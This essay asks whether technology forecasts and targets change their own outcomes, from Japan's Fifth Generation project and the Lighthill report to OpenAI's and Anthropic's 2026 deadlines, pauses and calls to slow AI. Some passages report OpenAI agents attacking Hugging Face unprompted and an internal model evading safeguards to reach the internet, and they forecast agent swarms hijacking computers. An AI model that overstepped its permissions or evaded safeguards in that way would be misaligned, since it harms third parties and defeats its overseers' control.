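In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The computers were meant to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and eventually to hold conversations and translate between languages. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, ran an institute staffed largely by researchers on loan from Japan's electronics companies. The government spent about $400 million.

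The target had its greatest effect abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate computing. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million over five years, and the European Community started the ESPRIT research programme. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade, more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had helped to inspire it.

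DARPA won support by promising Congress military products, including a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. These products needed advances in computer vision, reasoning and hardware, and DARPA assumed that all of these advances would come roughly on schedule. The plan resembled a chip roadmap, but chipmakers mostly knew how their next generation would work, while DARPA's researchers didn't know how to make a computer recognise a road reliably when the light changed. Their test vehicle could follow roads slowly, though shadows often caused errors, and DARPA ended the vehicle programme in the late 1980s.

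Japan's researchers built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, which ran logic programs quickly. Early publicity had suggested that the machines would converse and translate, but they couldn't, and ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Neither programme was a complete waste. The Japanese project trained a generation of computer scientists and produced useful research on parallel programming. The American one paid for work on parallel computers, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the American military organised the movement of troops and supplies with planning software that DARPA had funded.

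### Did the Japanese target cause the American programme?

Japan's announcement was probably only part of the reason other governments funded computing research. *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the American programme, describes DARPA officials who already wanted a large new effort in computing and whom the announcement helped to make the case to Congress. Without it, the United States would probably still have funded much of this research, but perhaps later and with less money. The announcement probably made more difference in Britain, where the government had spent little on AI for most of a decade.

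Japan's Fifth Generation project missed its aims because the problems were hard and ordinary computers improved quickly. It would probably have missed them even if other countries hadn't responded to the warning about Japan. The warning therefore probably wasn't self-defeating, even though Japan didn't come to dominate computing.

The targets may also have reduced later funding. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in Communications of the ACM that governments inflated an AI bubble in the 1980s. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from human specialists. When the bubble burst, AI went into what Haigh calls a two-decade slump.

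Some researchers had expected the slump. *A History of AI* quotes the opening of a 1984 conference session, "The Dark Ages of AI", which described a "deep unease" that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. The researcher Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that the big projects had failed within five years. If failed promises helped cause the slump, we should subtract the money AI lost in the 1990s from the money the targets brought in during the 1980s, and nobody knows whether the result is positive.

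### The Lighthill report

The best-known pessimistic forecast about AI came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him to survey the field as an outsider while researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. Lighthill spent 39 days on the work and claimed £491.40 for it, according to a footnote in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

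The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and several replies. Lighthill divided the field into three areas: the automation of practical tasks, computer models of the brain, and general work on robots and problem solving that was meant to connect the other two. He thought the first two had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and he considered the connecting work a failure.

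He blamed most of the disappointments on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it has to consider 10 billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead, and each extra step multiplies that number by ten. Programs could avoid this only by using a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, so they didn't become generally intelligent.

Lighthill also judged the researchers against their own promises, which had once helped to attract money. Some respected scientists had written to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He replied, in effect, that anyone who hears such predictions should check how the earlier ones turned out.

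He then forecast that over the next 25 years, work on practical automation and on the brain would advance, while general work on robots would keep falling short of its aims, lose prestige and eventually lose funding. Unusually for a forecaster, he pointed out that the council reading his report had substantial influence over what happened to British AI.

The funding part of the forecast soon came true in Britain. According to an archive's introduction to the report, a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and the council lasted almost a decade. The next attempt to organise a major AI effort came in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme.

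### Was it self-fulfilling?

There is a good case that Lighthill's forecast was self-fulfilling. He told a funder that the work connecting AI's other two areas would lose support, and the funder became much less willing to support it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied to him, argued that this work was basic research into how intelligence is possible, and that the other two areas could hardly flourish without it. If Sutherland was right, cutting it would have slowed the whole field, and the slow progress would then have seemed to prove Lighthill right.

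But the council may already have wanted a negative report. Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have worried about costs. If the council did want a negative report, Lighthill's may have given it a respectable reason for something it would have done anyway. Leading American laboratories also found money harder to get in the 1970s, according to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh. This suggests that British AI would have had a difficult decade even without Lighthill.

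Lighthill's report also didn't stop AI elsewhere. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh argues that the field grew steadily during the 1970s. According to Haigh's slides, one professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding or progress, but this growth is hard to reconcile with the popular story that the report caused a worldwide AI winter.

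Britain's research council had no control over AI research in other countries, so we can use their results to check the technical part of Lighthill's forecast. He reported that most people who had studied the question thought nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Nobody built one, even in the United States, where AI received far more money. So his pessimism about general intelligence was probably right for reasons unrelated to his influence.

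He was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He wrote that computer recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using AI to read handwritten cheques. Researchers outside Britain had kept working on the problem, so his forecast could not be self-fulfilling there.

In 1982, while defending his record, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI in Edinburgh to flourish by leading the university to reorganise the research. A review by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer that same year recommended a significant upgrade to Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group needed help.

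The evidence suggests that his forecast about British funding, unlike his forecast about general AI, was partly self-fulfilling. Without the report, Edinburgh might have kept more of its researchers and got a better computer, but it probably wouldn't have built a generally intelligent machine.

### When does a target help?

Chipmakers could usually see how to make the next generation of chips, even if the one after that was unclear. The Fifth Generation project had steady funding for ten years but still missed its main aims because it lacked a method that worked. Intel's chip delays show that even an approach that has worked for decades can become much harder to continue.

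A published schedule also helps most when many parties have to be ready at the same time. Chip suppliers needed to know when their customers would want a new machine. A researcher trying to get a computer to understand language mostly needs a better idea, and knowing everyone else's deadline doesn't help much with that.

Money helps most when it lasts long enough to finish the work. Chip companies could pay for each new generation of chips by selling the previous one, so they didn't depend on a government renewing its support. American fusion research had no such income. A 1980 law called for a demonstration fusion power plant by about 2000, but Congress never provided the money the law envisaged, and nobody built the plant. We can't tell from this whether the engineers would have succeeded with full funding.

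These conditions are plausible, but they are based on a handful of famous cases. Even Moore's forecast was one of several, and few people outside the industry have heard of the others. The Technium quotes his recollection of a 1964 panel at which executives from Texas Instruments, Westinghouse and other companies made their own predictions about chips.

This selection can make targets look much more effective than they are. Suppose an industry sets 100 technology targets and meets 10 of them, all of which it would have met anyway. If historians write about every success but only one failure in ten, they will describe 10 successes and 9 failures. Their readers will think that targets work about half the time, although the industry met only 10% of them and setting them made no difference. To measure the effect of targets, researchers would have to list them when people announce them, including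 the ones people later forget, and compare the results with progress on similar technologies that had no target.

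## Are forecasts and targets speeding AI up or slowing it down?

AI companies announce targets and warnings publicly, so we can compare their announcements with what they did next. An announcement probably mattered if it came before the action, the people who acted gave it as a reason, and they wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. The last condition is the hardest to check because we can't observe what would have happened in 2026 without the forecasts.

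### OpenAI's deadlines

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a forecast that was also a target for the company. He said on a livestream that it was "plausible" OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program".

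A prediction is an estimate of how likely an event is, while a target is something people are trying to achieve and can be useful even if they will probably miss it. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI might "totally fail" at this goal. If he privately thought OpenAI had a 30% chance of meeting it, he did nothing wrong by announcing it, but a reader who took the dates as a forecast would have been misinformed.

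We should judge a target by how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose OpenAI had a 60% chance of building the intern on time without a public target ($P_0$) and a 75% chance with one ($P_1$). If the target never got in the way, the share of successes that it caused is

$$\frac{P_1-P_0}{P_1} = \frac{0.75-0.60}{0.75} = 20\%.$$

Even a target that helped this much would deserve the credit for only one success in five.

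OpenAI would probably have built something like the intern anyway, because coding agents were already useful to its researchers and profitable to sell. Anthropic, which had no reason to meet OpenAI's deadline, also handed much more of its research to AI over the same period, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The public date may have helped decide which OpenAI teams got compute, but outsiders can't check this.

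### Who grades the target?

OpenAI said that it had met the first deadline on 6 September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) bases this claim on the company's own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate. Naam estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks in OpenAI's real work. If success falls off with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tests, the same AI would complete a three-day task (24 working hours) about 22% of the time. That would meet a 20% requirement but fall far short of an 80% one. Altman's post on X had also described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which the later definition leaves out.

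Much of the published evidence measures how heavily researchers use AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but that figure includes effort spent on dead ends.

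Other measures are closer to results. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI had also made more compute available. More than half of the agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks needed a person to intervene, and agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep up with these metrics.

A company that sets a target, pursues it and grades it can also succeed by choosing the measure late. Suppose there are five reasonable definitions of a research intern, and the company has a 30% chance of meeting each one by the deadline. If these chances are independent, the probability that it meets at least one is

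$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

OpenAI will probably meet its target if it can choose the definition afterwards, even though it would probably miss under any single definition fixed in advance. Real definitions overlap, so choosing afterwards helps less in practice. OpenAI may have had its definition in mind all along, but Altman's announcement didn't include a test.

The 2028 target has the same weakness. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as able to work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend). Some of its current agents may already fit a literal reading of that description. OpenAI could fix this now by publishing a list of tasks, setting a required success rate, and naming an outside grader.

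### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months (by March 2026). He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant Anthropic's code, the 90% forecast was about right. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies working with Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong, since even Google put the AI-written share of its code at only about half in the autumn of 2025.

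The forecast of "essentially all" looks worse. In June 2026, three months after that deadline, AI was "writing most of the code at major AI companies", according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. "Most" is much less than "essentially all", and major AI companies employ a small fraction of the world's programmers.

The share of code written by AI can also overstate how much human work AI replaced. A company could reach a 90% share if its programmers wrote as much code as before and AI wrote nine times that amount.

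Amodei was in a good position to make this forecast come true, because Anthropic sells a coding tool and its own engineers use it. He could have raised the share by telling them to use it more. But they already had good reasons to use it, and there's no evidence that his forecast changed their behaviour. Fortune (2026) describes him as largely accurate about when capabilities arrive and less accurate about their impact, which fits this case if arrival at his own company counts.

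### Does talk of a race start one?

People who want AI developed quickly often warn that a rival will otherwise develop it first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued that talking about a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make international cooperation harder.

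A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer loses 60 units by going slowly while its rival races, and 20 units by racing while its rival goes slowly, because racing causes accidents. If it thinks there is a probability $q$ that the rival is racing, it should race when

$$60q > 20(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 25%. A speech that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% would be enough, whether or not the speech was accurate. Once the developer starts racing, its rival has a reason to race too, and the claim becomes true.

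In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive for superintelligence, and that China's policy focused more on using AI throughout the economy. If he's right, American claims about a race resemble the warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which helped American officials win money for a larger programme of their own.

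It's hard to say how much these claims have sped AI up. American AI companies would compete with each other for customers even if China had no AI industry. The claims probably have more effect on proposals to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for example, rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Companies can also start a race by example. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because he thinks other companies will then copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and reports that those companies usually become more interested in that practice. But he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy makes others race towards superintelligence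 as well as towards better safety, and that the safety Anthropic is racing towards still isn't good enough.

### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known recent forecast that argues for a race. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected compute and algorithms each to improve about threefold a year, or tenfold combined, which is close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox later found. He also expected a single training cluster to cost $1 trillion by 2030, and the American government to take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028 to stay ahead of China.

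Some of the essay's influence is well documented. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended it to her followers in September 2024. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after it, which was managing more than $1.5 billion a year later, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its investors presumably knew his forecast and thought it was worth betting on.

That's still small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest technology companies are investing this year. The fund also mostly buys shares from other shareholders, which sends no new money directly to AI companies. And the spending boom had started before the essay appeared. In March 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre, and Aschenbrenner cited such plans as evidence.

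The essay may have had more influence in Washington. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. This resembles Aschenbrenner's proposal, but some commissioners were already worried about competition with China, so they may not have got the idea from him. So far, the government has mostly left AGI development to the companies.

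### Why the companies called for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By 9 September, OpenAI also wanted somebody to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

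Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He thought AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Based on the incident, he then forecast that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The real attack did little economic harm, so his case for urgency depended on this forecast, but the forecast would have been much easier to dismiss without the attack.

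A short timeline alone hadn't changed his mind. In a January essay, he predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, and Axios reported that he wrote it to jar people and provoke a debate. He began calling for a slowdown only in September, after the attack and the faster progress he described. He also says that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because AI systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making powerful ones safe.

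We can't rule out that the employees' letter influenced him too. He used its phrase and linked to the campaign's website, but he didn't list the letter among his reasons.

His one immediate commitment was to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Anthropic had started working with its evaluators by late November. This access would help other companies check whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow AI down directly.

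### What came before each pause

OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their work since the summer:

| When | What the company did | What happened beforehand | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | To strengthen security, testing and monitoring |
| September 2026 | OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission | The incident itself |
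| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January | METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and forecasters moved their dates earlier | To improve security and alignment |
| November 2026 | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | The same | To take a first step against AI improving itself without human involvement |

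Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents, and it probably wouldn't have paused when it did without the incidents. The company had been publishing its deadline for an automated AI researcher for almost a year, and that hadn't led it to stop training.

Anthropic's delay is more plausibly an effect of forecasting. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei insisted the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. The delay also followed alarming forecasts. On 10 November, Eli Lifland and his colleagues published their 2027 forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had been about 2030, and that he was now very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3–12 months.

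But Amodei said he wanted the delay to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He didn't present it as a response to Lifland's date. Pre-training was due to start in November, so Anthropic may have made the decision before Lifland's forecast came out. Its managers also didn't need outside forecasters to see how fast their own models were improving.

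There may also be commercial reasons for slowing down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after it listed its shares, and new shareholders might welcome lower spending. But it could also lose customers by delaying, and both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

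### How much slower?

The delay to pre-training will last at least six weeks. If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, and its time horizon otherwise doubled every four months, its horizon on any later date would be about 21% shorter than without the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so the real effect on capabilities will probably be smaller. But the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

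Moving staff could slow Anthropic for longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (roughly, "Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") reports that dozens of technical employees have switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. It adds that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

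The 14-day wait is likely to make less difference. Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If research goes $g$ times as fast with the new model and the wait lasts $w$ days, the time lost is

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right).$$

If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one, a 14-day wait delays research by about 2.3 days. Over six generations, that adds up to two weeks. Even if each model doubled the speed of research, the total delay would be only six weeks.

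Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He thinks it is optimistic to estimate that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and wants a law requiring 60–90 days. With a 90-day wait and the same 20% gains, the delay over six generations would be about three months.

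One company's delay also matters less if its rivals keep going. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon. These releases don't show that either company broke its word, because a company can train more slowly and still release what it has finished. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how quickly their pre-training is improving as a measure of pacing, which would make such promises easier to check.

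### The White House's response

President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express. In late September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

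The administration has since added deadlines to the accord. On 3 December officials met the companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Neither of these main commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they could still cause delays if an auditor found a serious problem and the company chose to fix it before continuing.

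So the American government hasn't behaved like the one in the earlier example, which slowed AI development as soon as forecasters gave a milestone a 50% chance. After the AI Futures Project published its November forecast, the White House only set dates for audits. This could change, as Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

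The companies are now asking for firmer rules than the accord contains. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Neither proposal has the force of law, and Diario TI points out that Amodei gave no values for his thresholds.

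### A warning can also be an advertisement

People who forecast that AGI is close usually want the world to be careful. But a forecast that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous also implies that it will soon be powerful enough to be valuable. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ for a milestone leads investors to speed it up and governments to slow it down, so that

$$f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p - 0.2p.$$

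If the true chance starts at 40% and a forecaster announces 80%, investors raise the true chance by 24 percentage points and governments lower it by 16, leaving it at 48%. If the two responses were equally strong, the chance would stay at 40% whatever she announced. Her forecast would then appear to have no influence, even though it had caused both a spending boom and a crackdown.

The clearest example of a warning that sped AI up involves Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that AGI could kill everyone. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he took part in that decision and the warnings came before it, so his account is better evidence than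 we have for most claims that a warning sped AI up. Neural networks were improving quickly by 2012, so somebody would probably have founded similar companies anyway, though perhaps a few years later.

*AI 2027* drew a similar complaint. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that its authors were making a frightening outcome more likely by presenting it as unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could change it. She worried that readers would give up on preventing it, an effect that doesn't depend on attracting investors. The authors did publish a second ending in which developers slow down, and they have since called for a pause.

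A single essay can forecast both benefits and dangers. Amodei opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, then warns that it might take over the internet within 6–12 months. An official could read this as a reason to regulate AI, and an investor could read it as a reason to buy shares.

Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis uses some urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously. This doesn't mean he made up his dates, but if he chooses some of his words for their effect, we should be more cautious about treating them as a plain report of what he believes. His shorter timeline also gave investors reason to think Google might soon have an extremely valuable product, whether or not he intended that.

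### Do forecasts just follow the results?

A sceptic could say all this gives forecasters too much credit. On this view, companies build better AI because it works and customers pay for it, and forecasters change their dates when they see the results. The recent revisions fit this view well. Lifland and his colleagues said METR's report was the biggest reason for their new forecast, and Hassabis's growing confidence came partly from progress in AI agents.

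The revisions in the other direction are a better test. Around New Year 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its timeline. If such forecasts strongly affected investment, some companies might have become more cautious, but the largest technology companies then increased their spending sharply. In November the group moved its dates much earlier, but Anthropic's market value fell in the weeks after it listed its shares. Many other things affected these decisions, but neither case suggests that investors were following the forecasters.

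This test covers only one group, and investors probably pay more attention to the heads of AI companies. It is also weak evidence about earlier years, when investors had fewer results to go on. DeepMind and OpenAI raised their first money before they had products to sell, so their backers had to rely on expectations. Anthropic can now show lenders its revenue, which is more informative than an essay about AGI. But lenders still need a forecast to judge whether that revenue will grow enough to cover the company's spending commitments.

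## How can forecasts guide plans that would change them?

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. It can't learn either from a single probability of AGI by 2030. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have made little use of forecasts.

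The usual remedy is a conditional forecast. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an online essay, recommends giving two probabilities of disaster, one if nobody responds to the warning and one if people do. Its author suspects that climate scientists are reluctant to publish forecasts that allow for new policies, because a reassuring number might weaken support for those policies. Publishing both numbers would let them warn people and still be accurate. It would also clear up some disagreements about AI, because two people can give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe simply because one expects strict regulation.

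### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, but their forecast is void and will not be scored if a substantial deliberate slowdown occurs.

Conditional betting markets do the same with money. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines a bet on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame, conditional on first giving up the pseudonym. Someone who pays 12 cents for a share gets the 12 cents back if Dynomight stays pseudonymous. Otherwise the share pays a dollar if Dynomight comes out against aspartame and nothing if not.

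Voiding a forecast when people act on it protects the forecaster from looking wrong because they heeded her. But it also discards evidence, and not at random. People are most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly, so the scored forecasts will come disproportionately from periods of slow progress. A forecaster who is unusually good at spotting dangerous acceleration may get little credit for it.

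If a slowdown comes partway through the forecast period, we can still score the part before it. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 60% chance of SAR evenly over 2027, while a sceptic spreads 10%, and companies halt development at the end of June without having reached SAR. The forecaster had given a 70% chance of no SAR by then, and the sceptic had given 95%. The evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 after a full year without SAR.

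Medical researchers do something similar with patients who leave a trial early, but the method works only if the reason for leaving is unrelated to the outcome. If the companies stopped because SAR was a few weeks away, counting those six months against her would be a mistake.

The wording of the condition matters too. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC) conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their training, so a strict judge could already declare those forecasts void. The November wording allows for more delay, because a six-week delay at one company probably isn't a substantial slowdown. A forecaster who wants a clear result could set a limit in advance, such as a three-month delay at the leading company.

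### A condition isn't a cause

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different policies. Asking for the chance of AGI by 2030 "given a pause" can produce a badly misleading estimate of a pause's effect.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Governments see some of the signs, so they pause AI development in 80% of fast worlds but only 10% of slow ones. A pause makes AGI by 2030 less likely in both:

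| | Chance of this world | AGI by 2030 without a pause | AGI by 2030 with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Slow world | 50% | 10% | 5% |

A pause happens 45% of the time, and in 40 of those 45 cases the world is fast. So the conditional forecasts are

$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pause}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.05}{0.45} = 45\%,$$

$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{no pause}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.1}{0.55} \approx 25\%.$$

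Both numbers are correct, and a well-calibrated crowd would give them. AGI by 2030 is almost twice as likely with a pause as without one because a pause is a sign that we are in a fast world, just as being in hospital is a sign that someone is ill. An opponent of a pause could wrongly cite the numbers as evidence that pausing would make AGI more likely. Dynomight makes the same point about conditional markets, whose prices show what to expect after seeing a decision but may be a poor guide to what the decision would cause.

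To estimate the effect of a pause, we have to keep the chances of the two worlds fixed at 50%. If $w$ stands for the world and $do(\text{pause})$ means that somebody imposes a pause whichever world it is,

$$P(\text{AGI} \mid do(\text{pause})) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pause}, w) = 27.5\%.$$

The same calculation without a pause gives 50%. A pause would therefore lower the chance of AGI by 2030 by 22.5 percentage points, although the ordinary conditional forecasts make it look as if a pause would raise the chance by 20 points.

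One solution is to ask forecasters for all four numbers in the table. They would need to define a fast world by something people can measure before the government decides, such as how much AI was speeding up research in mid-2027. If they defined it by progress in 2029, a successful pause could make a fast world look slow.

Even this may not fully solve the problem. Officials might have test results that forecasters haven't seen, and a pause would then be a sign of danger even among worlds that look the same to forecasters. We also see only one policy in one world, so we can score at most one of the four forecasts.

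### Letting chance decide

The problem would disappear if forecasters knew everything the government knew, because they would then learn nothing new about the world from its decision. It would also disappear if the government decided by tossing a coin, because pauses would then be equally common in fast and slow worlds. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed making government decisions with betting markets, notes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. As his title suggests, he thinks Dynomight exaggerates the problem.

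Random choice also helps keep forecasters honest. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, point out that we can check only the forecasts for the chosen option, because we never see the results of the others. Scoring experts on only those forecasts can reward them for steering the decision.

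For example, suppose a government wants to prevent a serious AI accident and will choose whichever policy its expert rates more highly. The expert knows that outside audits have a 60% chance of working and voluntary pledges have a 5% chance. If she is honest, the government chooses audits and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she claims that audits can't work, the government chooses pledges and her expected score improves to about 0.05. She scores better by persuading the government to choose the worse policy, because its failure is easier to predict.

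To remove this incentive, the government has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide the expert's score by that chance. If it chooses option $i$ with probability $\phi_i$, and her expected Brier score for that option is $B_i$, her expected total is

$$\sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{B_i}{\phi_i} = \sum_i B_i.$$

The probabilities cancel, so she can't gain by influencing the choice and does best by being honest about every option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the government can heavily favour the option that looks best. The experts don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that none is zero.

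But the government must sometimes choose a policy it expects to fail, which is the main objection in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023). If the government chooses pledges 5% of the time, the chance of preventing the accident falls from 60% to about 57%. It must also multiply the expert's score for pledges by 20, which makes her pay very erratic. The paper proposes using other people's forecasts as proxies, so that the government doesn't have to choose at random. That would work less well if all the experts shared the same mistake.

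Chen, Kash and Ruberry consider asking a single expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting the outcome of each one. They show that a decision maker can often get the expert to name the option the decision maker would prefer. This avoids choosing at random, but the decision then depends on one person's knowledge.

A government would probably not let a random rule decide whether to pause AI development. If it believed that a pause would prevent a catastrophe, it wouldn't accept even a 5% chance of the rule letting development continue. And if experts expected the government to ignore the random result, they would no longer have a reason to forecast honestly. Random choice is more practical for small, repeated decisions. A regulator with too few auditors could choose at random which companies to inspect first, then compare their security and speed of work with those of companies not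 yet inspected.

### Planning for several dates

Better conditional forecasts would still leave a wide range of possible dates. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around the most likely date. Defence planners already prepare this way for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely one is.

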